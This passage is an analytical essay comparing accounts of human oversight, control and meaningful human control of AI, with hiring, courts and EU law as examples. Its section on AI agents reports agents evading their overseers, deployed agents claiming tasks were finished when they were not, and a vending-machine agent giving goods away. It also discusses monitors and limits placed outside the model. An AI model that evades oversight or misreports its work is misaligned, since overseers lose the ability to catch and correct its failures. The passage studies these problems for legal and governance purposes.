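Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act more for its lack of evidence than for its vocabulary. They object that it presents oversight as effective without showing that it is or clearly defining what oversight requires, which leaves standards bodies to supply the definition. Most of the standards are not yet finished, so the criticism still applies.

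### Oversight as a layer of control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight much more widely. Its working definition describes human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. The 20 authors, from fields including computer science, psychology and law, developed their framework after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

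"Deliberate" means that someone must assign a person to the role and train them for it, so a doctor who happens to notice an error is not yet an overseer. Several people can also share oversight, with one checking single outputs, another reviewing doubtful cases and a third following the system's performance over time.

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a "control and safety layer" that ideally prevents bad outcomes, so control is part of the purpose of oversight. They also use "control" more narrowly, for the causal influence a person needs in order to intervene. Control is not a separate job from oversight in either sense.

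Their main example is software that examines head scans for acute bleeding. It marks suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and radiologists or emergency doctors use these results when deciding on treatment. This work forms the task layer. The oversight layer around it includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, safety officers who watch for a decline in the software's accuracy, and the time and communication channels they need.

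Gaube and colleagues often find it necessary to divide the oversight layer further:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before harm occurs. A radiologist corrects an error in the software's report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks at many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. A developer notices that accuracy is falling and eventually retrains the software.
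- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

Information can pass between the layers. The layers describe roles, so the same radiologist may use the software, override it in one case and report a pattern of errors to the developers. The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, but an officer who works from patient reports would usually hear of a problem later.

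Manheim and Homewood would classify the actions in the same hospital example differently. They would call the radiologist's correction control, because it prevents a failure during use. The developer's discovery that accuracy is falling would be oversight, and the retraining that follows would be control, because it shapes what the software does next.

The two vocabularies conflict more directly over guardrails that developers set before a system runs. Gaube and colleagues doubt that people can oversee networks of several AI agents in real time, and they suggest that containment with such guardrails could enable "anticipatory oversight". Manheim and Homewood class a programmed limit as technical control, and they use "anticipatory" for the way the prospect of a later review encourages care now. A contract that promised "anticipatory oversight" without defining it could therefore mean either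 preset guardrails or the effect of expecting a review.

### Meaningful human control

The third account comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, the phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation whose name does not refer to the AI Act. The idea was that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore be morally responsible for them.

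The principle of meaningful human control won wide support before it had a detailed theory. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports that the scholar Heather Roff questions the emphasis on physical control, arguing that processes, rules and institutions can also maintain control over the use of force. She worries that people will prefer older weapons that may do more harm, simply because a human pushes the button.

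Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They start from cases in which someone is present but lacks control. A person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects the outcome but lacks both the information and the options to influence what matters morally. Another may act intentionally without understanding what the system can do. Holding either person criminally responsible could be unfair and might fail in court.

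Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a better test in the philosophy of free will. Fischer and Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail the first condition, because the fear overrides even strong reasons to act. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied these conditions to people and machines acting together, which gave them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

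The first is **tracking**. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts, and it must keep doing so if either changes. They illustrate a failure with software that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. A husky in the snow would have fooled it. A hiring program could fail similarly if it picked good engineers by favouring the university that most past employees had attended. Its choices might look sound for years, but it would be tracking the university and not the ability the employer cared about.

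The second condition, **tracing**, is that it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver may be incapable of proper judgment at the moment of the crash, but he is still responsible because he decided to drink before driving. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should likewise check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do. If the design is at fault and he could not have known, responsibility may lie with the people who built or inspected the system.

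Neither condition requires someone to be watching. The reasons a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators, even if the operator disagrees. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking, which concerns how closely a machine's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons and goals, with classic control theory in engineering, which concentrates on the causal link between controller and machine. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider such control necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

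Eggert (2024), in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean direct, real-time human control over life-and-death decisions. She takes this to be its usual sense. She wants to keep the idea but thinks its supporters expect too much of it. She tests it on three concerns about autonomous weapons that Christof Heyns, then a United Nations special rapporteur, raised in 2013.

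The first is **compliance**. Autonomous weapons may be unable to distinguish civilians from combatants, or to judge whether harm to civilians would be excessive. A human in control could stop some unlawful attacks. But the laws of war permit some killing that is morally wrong, such as the collateral killing of civilians in pursuit of an unjust aim, so even perfect compliance would not make the weapons' use right. Eggert thinks we must first establish which principles should apply to such weapons.

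The second is **dignity**, the concern that it is inherently wrong to leave a decision about someone's life to an algorithm. Eggert concludes that human control does not guarantee that dignity will be respected. The third is **responsibility**, the concern that nobody may be answerable for wrongful harm. She thinks human control can help here, but mainly by turning the harm into a wrongful omission by the person who failed to intervene.

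Part of the appeal of autonomous weapons is their superhuman speed, which also makes them hard for people to control. Some writers reply that people already exercise control when they set objectives, choose targets and estimate collateral damage. Eggert answers that control before activation does not rule out the need for control afterwards. If that need exists, she argues, the case for meaningful human control is ultimately a case for banning these weapons.

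Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, recognise the same three problems in civilian fields such as health care and finance. They could also arise in hiring. A recruiter who confirms a program's rejections might comply with discrimination law and still treat people unfairly. Applicants might find a rejection just as demeaning when a person has confirmed it, and the confirmation might mainly give the firm someone to blame.

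### Two hard cases

Suppose a supervisor can halt a hiring program at any moment, but her screen shows only how many letters it has sent, so she cannot tell when to halt it. In another firm, nobody can stop the hiring program, but an auditor discovers after a month that it has been rejecting applicants because it misread their foreign diplomas. The table shows how the three accounts apply to these two cases.

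| Account | The supervisor | The auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Homewood | She has a control, but not the conditions that make it work. Oversight is missing because she cannot detect failures. | He provides oversight. If someone then corrects the program, that is control. |
| Gaube and colleagues | She has control in the sense of causal influence. Without monitoring, there is no effective oversight. | He provides systemic or compliance oversight, provided that it is his assigned task and he can at least raise the alarm. |
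| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Her button does not amount to meaningful control. | He gives nobody control over the past month, but he can show what the program was really tracking and help to trace the fault. |

All three accounts hold that the supervisor's button is not enough, but they suggest different remedies. Gaube and colleagues would ask whether she has the right information, can notice the warning signs in it and can interpret them, so the obvious remedy is a better screen. If the letters go out too fast for any screen to help, Manheim and Homewood's approach points to limits set in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also consider the designers and managers who gave her a button without the knowledge to use it. If anyone is to blame for a bad batch, it is more likely to be them. On Eggert's analysis, the danger is that the firm will attribute the harm to the supervisor's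 failure to act, although she had no way of knowing that she should.

Manheim and Homewood call the auditor's work oversight, as do Gaube and colleagues, but they disagree about whether it is also control. Manheim and Homewood insist that it is not, while Gaube and colleagues place it in the same control and safety layer as a radiologist's correction of a single report. The difference matters to the applicants the program rejected that month, because the audit cannot get them a job that someone else has taken.

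In an easier case, the disagreement is mostly about words. If the supervisor had a good screen, spotted the bad batch and stopped it, Manheim and Homewood would call this oversight followed by control, while Gaube and colleagues would call all of it oversight. None of them would think the firm had done anything wrong.

### Should the terms stay separate?

The most serious objection to separating the terms is that the line between them depends on how the system is described. The worker on the factory line is an overseer in one diagram and part of the control system in another, so a firm could change the worker's classification by redrawing its diagram. Manheim and Homewood admit that other cases are also blurred, such as systems whose autonomy varies, where the same person may intervene only when needed at one time and make every substantive decision at another.

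They reply that a firm must state its method and purpose clearly, whichever label it chooses. A firmer reply would set the boundary at the point of harm instead of at the edge of the machine. A worker who removes a faulty product before it leaves the factory protects the customer, while a later recall may come too late. For a job applicant, the boundary is the moment a rejection takes effect. This test does not settle every case, because some harms build up gradually. Stopping a program that has been narrowing the pool of applicants for weeks both remedies a harm and prevents more of it.

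Merging the terms creates a different problem. A firm that only carries out audits can then claim to have human oversight, and applicants may believe that someone can step in before a decision affects them. Wilson and colleagues call language that presents a system in the best light in this way "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing". They partly blame the metaphor of the loop. In everyday speech, someone kept "in the loop" receives information and normally need not do anything. In a robot's control loop, sensor readings go in and instructions come back to the motors. A manager who receives weekly statistics about a hiring program is in the loop only in the everyday sense, but the phrase suggests that the manager can change what the program does.

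Gaube and colleagues give a partial answer. Their definition requires intervention as well as monitoring, so statistics that nobody can act on do not count as oversight. They also offer a template for firms to record, for each layer, who may act, with what authority and how often. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found that two formally designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other.

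The answer is incomplete because they count flagging a case or escalating a decision as an intervention, and they say only that oversight often needs several layers. An employer whose auditor flags problems once a month could therefore claim to have oversight. To call it effective, the employer would have to show that harm had become less likely or less severe, which a rejected applicant could hardly check. A single broad term is safe in a law only if the law also specifies what the overseer must be able to do and by when. Article 14 lists the abilities but sets no deadline for using them, except for biometric matches.

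## Approving, correcting and setting limits in advance

Manheim and Homewood put a recruiter who must approve each rejection in the same category as one who can halt a batch of them, because both exercise control while the program runs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what happens if the recruiter does nothing. No rejections go out in the first case, and all of them do in the second.

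Baum and Laux made their taxonomy because people use "human in the loop" for very different arrangements. In machine learning, the phrase can mean an annotator whom a program repeatedly asks to label the examples it is least certain about. It can also mean a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The program needs the annotator's labels, but the hiring recommendation may go through without the manager looking at it.

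### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux use **in the loop** only in its strict sense, where the process cannot effectively produce an output without the person's contribution. They compare this person to a gate, whereas a person **on the loop** is more like a switch. If nobody outside the process steps in, it produces an output by default, but the person on the loop can prevent, change or override that output, or change the process itself.

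A person on the loop can act on more than the output. If the head of personnel sees that a recruiter has too many rejections to confirm, he can give her fewer cases, improve the interface she uses or ask the provider to adjust the program. He is on the loop because the process would have run without him, while the recruiter is in the loop.

A scale that measures only how much authority the machine has makes it easy to miss the difference between approving an action and vetoing it. On the influential scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the computer carries out its suggestion at level five if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. The scale presents this as one more small step towards automation. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind, because a human who does not respond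 blocks the action at level five but permits it at level six.

Requiring approval and allowing a veto lead to different results when the recruiter is short of time. Suppose a program proposes 400 rejections, 20 of them wrong, and she can read only 100 properly before noon. If mistakes are equally common throughout, she will find about five. If every letter needs her approval, the other 300 applicants wait until she gets to them. If she has only a veto that expires at noon, those 300 letters go out unread, and about 15 of them are wrong. But an approval requirement won't prevent those mistakes if her manager expects an empty queue by noon, because she will then approve the 300 without reading them.

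Many real systems mix the two arrangements. Suppose a program automatically rejects applicants with very low scores and refers doubtful ones to the recruiter. She is not in the loop of the whole process, because the program rejects some applicants without her. Strictly, she is not on the loop either, because the referred cases wait for her and produce no output by default. The definitions give a clear answer only if we treat the two groups of applicants as separate processes.

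Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of a process, and they illustrate this with a car that drives itself:

- The car changes lanes only when the driver confirms, so she is in the loop for lane changes.
- It chooses its own route around traffic, but she can override the choice, so she is on the loop for routing.
- It brakes in an emergency faster than she can react, so she cannot correct the braking as it happens. If she can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within a range that the law sets, she still influences the braking in advance.

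There is therefore no single answer to whether "the car" has a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood's distinction had a similar weakness, since a firm could turn an overseer into part of the control system by redrawing its diagram. Baum and Laux's version is harder to manipulate because each label depends on a fact that someone can check. An inspector can test whether the driver is in the loop for lane changes by asking her to sit still and seeing whether the car changes lanes.

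### Whether the person who approves is an overseer

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and positioned to monitor a system consciously and to intervene if necessary, to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. They claim that an overseer, in that role, is always on the loop, meaning that she can intervene in the decision process but is not a necessary part of it.

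A recruiter who must click "approve" is therefore not necessarily an overseer, because she could approve every rejection without forming a view on any of them. Baum and Laux use this point to compare the two main EU laws. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR suggests a person in the loop, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. They think a well-prepared person on the loop may provide such oversight better than someone who approves everything.

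A head of personnel who must sign the list of rejections before the letters can go out is in the loop, even if he signs it every Friday and has never struck out a name. Reading the list more carefully would make his role more useful, but it would not change his causal role.

Someone who watches and rightly does nothing is a different case. Suppose the program sends its letters by itself, and a recruiter spends the morning checking them and finds no mistakes. Her checking makes no difference to any of those letters, but Baum and Laux still see value in it, because she has vouched for the letters and would have stopped a bad one. They think much of effective oversight consists of this kind of watching. It is difficult to prove, though, because a log of interventions would look the same if she had not checked the letters at all.

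When the recruiter stops a letter, she becomes causally necessary for that applicant's outcome, just as an approver would be. Baum and Laux distinguish between her role in the process and her role in a single outcome. She is on the loop of the process, except in the cases she changes.

The claim that overseers are always on the loop is less well supported than the definitions. The definition of an overseer does not rule out a recruiter who has the training and time to read every application before she approves a rejection. She is prepared, she monitors the program's work, and she can intervene by refusing. Baum and Laux exclude her because they define oversight as external to the decision process, but it is unclear whether the legislators shared this view. Article 14, headed "Human oversight", requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, which makes them gates.

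The car example suggests a reply. An identification system produces its match by default, and the two people can reject it, so they are on the loop of the matching. They are in the loop only of what the police or a stadium's stewards do about the match. Similarly, a careful recruiter could be on the loop of the scoring program and in the loop of the rejections. This reply preserves the claim, but it also puts almost anyone who approves a machine's output on the loop of the machine. An overseer then differs from someone who merely clicks in her preparation and ability to judge, not in her causal position. Baum and Laux could accept much of this, since they do not aim to interpret the AI Act's own terms and they say that the right position is usually necessary for oversight but not sufficient.

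### One person in both roles

Baum and Laux allow for one person to hold both roles. A driver who sets the destination is in the loop of that decision, because the car cannot choose one without her, and she also oversees the driving from outside the loop. Combining the roles can cause conflicts. Someone who takes part in a process learns how it works, which helps her notice problems. But she may also have an interest in it running smoothly, or get used to its suggestions, and so lose the critical distance an overseer needs.

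This conflict can arise in courts, because the AI Act treats systems that support judicial decisions as high-risk. According to AlgoSoc's research project description, *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, institutions typically oversee decision-support tools by keeping a professional in the loop to interpret, review and, if necessary, challenge the results. A court may therefore rely on the judges who use such a tool to oversee it as well.

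*Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) examines what would follow if courts did this, considering the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to decisions made with AI support. It concludes that overseeing these systems is too big a task for such judges alone. It proposes a different role for them that would meet the AI Act's requirements and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

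An example from Baum and Laux helps show why the task is so big. A judge deciding on parole or a sentence receives a score that estimates how likely the offender is to commit another crime. She weighs the score against the facts of the case and her own legal reasoning, and no decision is made without her. This is a demanding job, but it gives her little basis for overseeing the tool. If the scores are too high for one group of offenders, she is unlikely to see this in a single file. She would need results from many cases, including those of other judges. She may also have relied on the tool in past decisions, which would make it awkward for her to conclude that it is faulty.

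Another study of the same problem, *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026), argues that judges should not bear sole responsibility because they may lack full control over these systems. It recommends dedicated oversight bodies that combine human design with human review. Such a body could find a pattern that no single judge would see, but usually only after several people had been sentenced. Each judge would therefore still need to be able to disregard a score in the case before her.

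Baum and Laux suggest two ways of reducing the conflict, which would also suit the courts. One is to have someone independent review patterns or legal compliance, using the layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. The other is to design the system to flag disagreements between the user's judgment and an independent benchmark. A court could, for example, compare a judge's decisions with those of colleagues who had never seen the scores. Baum and Laux do not think either measure removes the conflict.

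Taking the person out of the loop does not guarantee independence either. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. The system sends alerts by itself, and she can override its priorities or change its thresholds, so she is on the loop. But after working with it for a long time, she has come to recognise dangerous developments in her patients partly through its predictions, and she may rely on this way of seeing even when she overrules an alert. Her independence depends on whether she could have reached the same view by other means.

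An overseer on the loop also has less practice. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argued that automation often makes the human work that remains more demanding. A recruiter who used to read every application now has to recognise the rare bad rejection after months of reading hardly any applications.

### Acting at the time, afterwards or beforehand

Baum and Laux distinguish three ways a person on the loop can act. In **synchronous** oversight, the person monitors the system and can step in before an output takes effect, as when a recruiter watches outgoing letters and stops one. In **asynchronous** oversight, the person periodically reviews the system's work and changes what it does next. For example, the recruiter studies last week's rejections and asks the provider to correct how the program reads foreign diplomas. In **anticipatory** oversight, the person sets limits before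 the system acts, such as barring the program from rejecting anyone with a foreign diploma.

Only synchronous oversight lets the overseer change the result in the case at hand. Asynchronous and anticipatory oversight change the conditions for later cases. Baum and Laux nevertheless classify synchronous and asynchronous oversight as reactive, because in both the overseer responds to something the system has done. In anticipatory oversight, the overseer considers whether the range of things the system may do is narrow enough.

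Whether oversight is synchronous does not depend on how much time passes. Baum and Laux describe a recruiter who reviews a week's rejections in one sitting before any of them takes effect, and they call this synchronous "with latency". The example fits badly with their own definitions, because a review that must happen before decisions take effect is a gate. The recruiter remains on the loop only if the rejection letters go out at a fixed time, whether or not she has finished reading.

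This scheme also has no obvious place for reversing a decision that has already taken effect. At nine, a recruiter reversed the rejection that had gone out at two in the morning. She was too late to act synchronously, since the applicant had already received the letter. Baum and Laux describe asynchronous oversight as aiming at the system's future behaviour, but she changed a past decision and left the program as it was. Yet reversal is one of the abilities in Article 14, and it may still get this applicant an interview, while correcting the program helps only later applicants.

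### Why agents are the hard case

AI agents work in many steps, using tools such as email, calendars and databases. An agent that selects job applicants counts as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen and rank CVs, conduct first interviews by chat, schedule further interviews and draft rejections. Instead of one score per applicant, the recruiter has a long series of small actions to check, some of which affect other applicants too.

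*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies, and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If the leader approves each action, she gains little from having the agent. If she only reviews overall patterns occasionally, she may notice a problem too late to prevent it.

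The agent's mistakes may not show in any single action. Baum and colleagues imagine a week in which it declines several meetings, each time for a sensible reason. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students who wanted supervision. The researcher cares about mentoring and would never have agreed to this pattern. In another example, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to one colleague after another. Each has a good reason to ask, but the manuscript soon circulates more widely than her duty of confidentiality allows.

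A recruitment agent could cause similar harm. It might offer interviews at short notice because those slots are free, and lose applicants who have to arrange childcare. Each invitation would look reasonable, and the recruiter would have no wrong rejection to override.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the control Article 14(4) presupposes is difficult to establish over agents. The article assumes that people can understand what a system is doing while it does it, and can stop or reverse its actions. Agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, particularly when several interact.

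Stopping an agent or undoing its actions can be difficult. An emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if someone has specified those events beforehand, and an agent may meet situations that nobody foresaw. Rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state. Some actions also can't be undone: a recruiter can restore a deleted file but cannot take back a rejection that an applicant has already read. Gardhouse and colleagues add that system providers often depend on another company's AI model and may not receive enough information about it to help overseers understand its behaviour.

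Much also depends on the setting. The second version of Anthropic's vending-machine agent did much better in the company's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

An agent may also evade its overseers. Nannini and colleagues note that a language model may have learned to do this from examples of people and organisations evading oversight, or from training that rewarded evasion. Instructing it not to evade oversight is therefore no guarantee that it won't. They also cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. An overseer who relies on an agent's own reports could therefore miss the failures she is meant to catch. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the main safeguards have to be outside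 the model, where the agent cannot override them. For example, a recruitment agent that must not send offers should have no access to the function that sends them.

Article 14 can still be satisfied despite these difficulties, because it requires human approval before every action only in biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, according to Nannini and colleagues, the provider's risk assessment determines whether people should review actions afterwards, follow them in real time or approve them first. An agent that suggests interview times, for example, may need little more than a later review.

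Nannini and colleagues think a later review is not enough when an agent takes irreversible actions, such as sending messages to third parties, making payments or changing a live database, and the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. They call for measures such as confirmation before important actions and, where possible, a way to undo them. To keep confirmations from holding up other work, the system should pause only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. For example, if a recruiter has to approve one applicant's rejection, the agent can go on arranging another applicant's interview.

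Requiring confirmation works well for single actions with serious effects. It works less well for the applicants who need childcare, because no invitation they receive is serious enough to need confirmation. Someone would have to notice the pattern across invitations or rule it out in advance.

### Limits set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose adding anticipatory oversight to reactive oversight. The person in charge, whom they call the principal, writes a "normative agenda" that sets out what the agent should aim for and the limits within which it may act. The agenda has four kinds of content, which the table applies to a recruitment agent.

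| Content of the agenda | Example for a recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Fill the vacancy with a qualified person, and treat this as more important than speed |
| Authorisation boundaries | The agent may schedule interviews but may not send rejections or contact current employers |
| Considerations for cases that the rules do not settle | Applicants should have a fair chance to attend, whatever their working hours or family duties |
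| Escalation triggers | Ask a recruiter if a CV is unclear, or if many applicants from one group drop out |

The triggers connect anticipatory oversight with reactive oversight, because the agent has to hand a matter to a person when a condition in the agenda applies. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, a recruiter who receives such a case is a gate if the agent must wait for her answer. The same overseer may therefore set the limits, monitor the agent and approve a few of its actions.

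Baum and colleagues expect the agenda to be incomplete when the agent starts work. They describe a cycle in which the principal sets the agenda, the agent acts, and the principal reviews what it did and revises the agenda. The researcher who discovers that her agent has been turning students away realises she holds a commitment she never wrote down. She adds it, and the next week's work tests the new version. The review can also reveal conflicts between aims, such as when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to a funder.

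This way of working has precedents outside AI. Sheridan's theory of supervisory control gives a person who supervises an automated machine five tasks: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. As automation increases, monitoring becomes harder, and more of the supervisor's work has to happen before and after the machine runs. Managers who delegate also set goals beforehand and assess the results later. But a manager can usually rely on an employee's training and experience, and can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues think someone delegating to an AI agent can't reliably do either, and so must spell out more of what they want.

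Writing down limits does not make an agent follow them. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to make the agenda effective: training the agent to respond to it, restrictions inside the agent's own decision process, and restrictions outside it, such as blocked functions and monitors that raise an alarm. The system must also be able to represent the principal's reasons and their exceptions, not just a flat list of rules. It must keep records that the principal can realistically read, including patterns across many actions. Changes to the agenda must reach the agent reliably and soon enough to matter.

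Baum and colleagues match these conditions to the abilities in Article 14(4). Readable records help an overseer understand and monitor the agent. An agenda that expresses reasons helps her interpret what the agent did. The ability to revise the agenda, together with alarms and handovers, helps her override or stop the agent. They name no counterpart for awareness of automation bias. This omission matters because someone who reads an agent's explanations of its own behaviour may come to trust them too much.

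Setting limits in advance also matches some oversight abilities more closely than others. A rule set last month does not let a recruiter override today's rejection. She can do that only if the agent refers the case to her or she can enter the process herself. This is why Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as a complement to reactive oversight, not a replacement.

It is less clear who has to write the agenda. Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer usually does, since the employer knows what the agent is for and who might suffer from its mistakes. They suggest that this duty could fall under Article 26, while Article 14 would require the provider to build an agent that can follow and record such limits. Providers could also supply default agendas. Nannini and colleagues expect the provider to specify which actions need confirmation, but want the deployer to be able to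 adjust this, because the acceptable level of autonomy varies.

Current law might not compel deployers to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues do not think the general duty to follow the provider's instructions clearly extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. Employers who do set them up also take a risk, because a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. If it could, some employers might prefer to leave the provider's default limits unchanged.

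### Oversight or merely design

Every design decision limits what a system will do later, so it would be easy to call any setting "anticipatory oversight". A provider could then say that its engineers had overseen a program by writing it. Baum and Laux use three criteria together to prevent this:

- The person acts during the provider's runtime, which lasts from the system's first deployment until its retirement, and her choices affect a live decision process.
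- The limits are for a specific context in which someone uses the system, not for its behaviour in general.
- She can inspect what the system does and revise the limits in response.

Baum and Laux distinguish oversight from design mainly by whether people can revise a choice. If nobody can revisit it during the system's life, they consider it design. A fixed rule that no user of a hiring program can change is therefore design, however well it protects applicants. The same rule can be anticipatory oversight if an employer sets it for a particular vacancy, looks at the results and adjusts it. The built-in constraints in Recital 73, which a system cannot override, could be either, depending on whether the people responsible for the system can revise them.

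The criteria require someone to be able to revise the limits, even if they never do. An employer might set up a recruitment agent and never open its monthly reports. By the criteria alone, the employer's position would still be anticipatory. Baum and Laux add that such a position counts as human oversight only if the person also meets their definition of an overseer, someone prepared to monitor and intervene. Baum and colleagues are stricter and require the principal to actually track, inspect and revise. They warn of "oversight theatre", in which a firm keeps agendas and inspection records that satisfy an auditor but change nothing about what the agent does. Their conditions make this easier to recognise but cannot prevent it.

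This work also takes time, because the principal must read records regularly and keep the agenda consistent as she revises it. If her employer adopted an agent to save her time, it may not want her to spend much of that time on oversight. It may also have already fixed some of the limits, for example through a data policy that she cannot change.

A further objection is that Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use. Nannini and colleagues insist that this oversight must be effective, and that arrangements made at the design stage are not enough. Limits that a provider sets before sale and never reviews do not meet this standard. An employer who revises the limits between one week's applications and the next has a better case for meeting it, since the agent is in use throughout. But if no trigger refers a case to a person and nobody can stop the agent, the employer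 has set rules for the agent without overseeing what it does as it acts. On this reading, limits set in advance can provide much of the oversight of an agent, but not all of it.

Baum and colleagues read the evidence as suggesting that deployed agents do not yet meet the paper's three conditions in any demanding sense. They argue that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and the technology cannot support it, firms should postpone using them instead of lowering the standard. They leave open whether a firm that went ahead would also breach Article 14, because the measures that article requires depend on a system's risks, autonomy and context. Nannini and colleagues take a firmer view of agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They argue that a provider that cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as it did when assessed cannot meet the Act's requirements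 for high-risk systems, including the one on human oversight.

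## Human intervention in data protection law

An employer whose AI agent rejects applicants by itself must comply with the GDPR as well as the AI Act. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, human involvement can either keep a decision from being solely automated or let the applicant challenge one that was. The AI Act adds a third kind of human involvement, the power to stop the system.

| | Involvement that avoids Article 22(1) | Intervention under Article 22(3) | Stopping a system under Article 14 of the AI Act |
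|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before the decision is final | After the decision | While the system is running |
| Who sets it in motion | The controller, for every decision | The person affected, by asking | The overseer |
| What it can change | The decision in hand | The decision already made | Whatever the system would have done next |
| What follows if it is missing | The decision is solely automated, and unlawful unless an exception applies | The controller has withheld a safeguard | The provider may have failed to design for oversight |

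Oversight, control and intervention cannot replace one another. Halting a hiring program does not reopen the case of an applicant it has already rejected. A recruiter who decides every application herself may keep her firm outside the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR, even if she has no way to switch the program off.

If a person is really involved before the decision, the applicant loses the rights to obtain intervention and contest the outcome, which apply only to solely automated decisions. If a recruiter rejected her after reading her application, she has no right under Article 22 to make the firm look again. She may not even learn that a program scored her. The GDPR requires controllers to tell people about automated decision-making and the logic behind it, but Levitina points out that a firm could read this duty narrowly and disclose nothing whenever a person takes part. The applicant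 then cannot tell whether that person did anything. Levitina argues that firms should always disclose the automation and the extent of human involvement.

Intervention after the decision also has gaps. Article 22(3) does not specify who must hear the applicant's objection. Levitina argues that it must be a person, since another layer of automation could not logically be the final judge of an automated decision. But the applicant has no influence over how well that person handles the objection.

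In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Schwemer and Koivisto ask whether such intervention might be legitimate simply because someone is present and therefore accountable, or whether that person might need real power to correct the result. They find the same uncertainty in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform may remove a post automatically, but "appropriately qualified staff" must be involved when the user complains, and the removal may already have done its harm by then. They suggest that the EU could use its current revision of digital law to define oversight, intervention and review once for all these laws.

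### What counts as a human part

Article 22 does not define "solely". The authorities interpret it using guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in February 2018 as the Article 29 Working Party. The main passages appear in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. Under the guidelines, the controller must make sure that oversight of the decision is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. A controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

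The guidelines use "oversight" here where Article 22 uses "intervention". Under the guidelines, a person's oversight determines whether a prohibition applies, which is not its purpose in Article 14 of the AI Act.

A decision is clearly not solely automated if a person reviews a recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding. The AEPD borrows a clear example of a solely automated decision from the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, in which a factory monitors a worker's output automatically and calculates his pay for each shift from the data. Most recruitment falls between these two cases. A recruiter who agrees with the program four hundred times in a row may have considered every application or none of them, and the outcomes would look the same.

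The AEPD therefore examines the person's position and not only the results. The person first needs the formal power to change the outcome. Suppose a report on a prisoner's request for parole includes a prediction of reoffending. A prison officer who carries out the judge's decision cannot change either the prediction or the decision, so the officer's involvement does not count as human intervention. The person also needs enough training to dispute the result, as a specialist could dispute an automated diagnosis in her own field.

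Independence is harder to establish. An organisation that has invested heavily in a system may discourage its staff from questioning it. It may cap the number of decisions they can dispute, or penalise those who dispute them. The AEPD recommends continuous review of the decision process, in some cases by more than one person.

Finally, the reviewer needs the means to do the work, including enough time. The AEPD gives the example of a person who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which is about 21 pages a minute over eight hours. A recruiter who has four hours to confirm 400 rejections has 36 seconds for each. The reviewer must also be able to act before the decision takes effect. If a system denies a passenger boarding and the reviewer sees the case only after take-off, the reviewer had no part in that decision, whatever their authority.

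### The Dutch tool

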